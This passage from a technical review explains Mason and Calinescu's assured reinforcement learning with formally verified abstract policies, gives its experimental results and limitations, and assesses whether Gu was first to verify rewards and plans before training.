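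In 2017, Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, in *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, went further and checked complete plans before training. In one of their tasks, a robot collects flags in a building and then has to reach a goal area. Cameras monitor four doorways, and the mission ends if a camera detects the robot. The robot must reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.75 and collect more than two flags on average. The method has three stages:

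1. The designer builds a small MDP that records which room the robot is in and its progress with the flags, but not its exact position. This model has 448 states, compared with 14,976 in the full environment.
2. A program generates abstract policies, which determine only which room the robot enters next, and PRISM checks them against the requirements. Of 10,000 policies chosen at random, 14 passed.
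3. The user selects one of the best, and the robot trains in the full environment without the actions that contradict it. It still has to learn where the flags are and where to cross each doorway.

The second task was to help a person with dementia wash their hands. The system could give a voice prompt or call a caregiver, and the probability of a call had to be between 0.05 and 0.2 each time. Of 10,000 abstract policies, 786 passed.

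| | Flag collection | Hand washing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | goal reached with probability at least 0.75 | caregiver called with probability 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Result without an abstract policy | 0.72 | 0.0004 |
| Results with three abstract policies | 0.78, 0.81 and 0.90 | 0.08, 0.13 and 0.18 |
| Training episodes without an abstract policy | 20 million | 1 million |
| Training episodes with an abstract policy | 100,000 | about 100 million |

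The agents met the requirements only with an abstract policy, but restricting an agent's actions can shorten or lengthen training. In flag collection, agents with an abstract policy needed 200 times fewer episodes, and the agent with the best of the three policies earned more reward than the unrestricted agent. In the hand-washing task, training took about 100 times as many episodes. Mason and colleagues explain that the abstract policies prevented prompts in many situations, so the agent had fewer opportunities to learn which style of voice worked best. They repeated each experiment five times, so their results are more reliable than Gu's single timings.

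Unlike a shield, this method doesn't protect the robot while it is learning, because its guarantee assumes that the robot has already learned the safest way through each doorway. Room B has only one entrance, so a robot that visits it passes the same camera twice. At the edge of the camera's view, the probability of detection is 0.05 per crossing, and the robot gets in and out undetected with a probability of 0.95² ≈ 0.90. In full view of the camera, the probability of detection rises to 0.15 per crossing, and the robot's chance of getting in and out undetected falls to 0.85² ≈ 0.72, below the required 0.75. A robot that is still learning can therefore break the requirement while following a verified plan.

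The random search is also a weaker diagnosis than shield synthesis, because failing to find a policy doesn't prove that the task is impossible. If only one abstract policy in a million met the requirements, 10,000 random attempts would find none about 99% of the time.

### Was Gu the first?

In the proceedings of a 2024 workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems, Gu made too broad a claim in calling the pre-analysis, the reward automata and their verification "the first attempts". Mason and colleagues had already used a model checker before training to find out which plans met their requirements. In 2018, Mallozzi and colleagues verified a driving reward in UPPAAL, corrected mistakes in it and then used it for training. Gu cites neither. Gu and colleagues had also run the query for a safe path a few months earlier, in the ten CommonUppRoad scenarios.

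Some of Gu's work seems new compared with these papers. Neither Mason's nor Mallozzi's paper has an equivalent of Gu's first query, which tests the sensing. Gu also checks the reward together with a model of the car's movements, which helps to avoid false alarms. The simpler environment model of Mallozzi and colleagues can cause false alarms by combining speeds and positions that a real car might never reach.

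Gu might therefore be the first to combine a check of sensing, a search for safe paths, a shield and a reward check in one model of a self-driving car. Only a systematic literature search could confirm this narrower claim.
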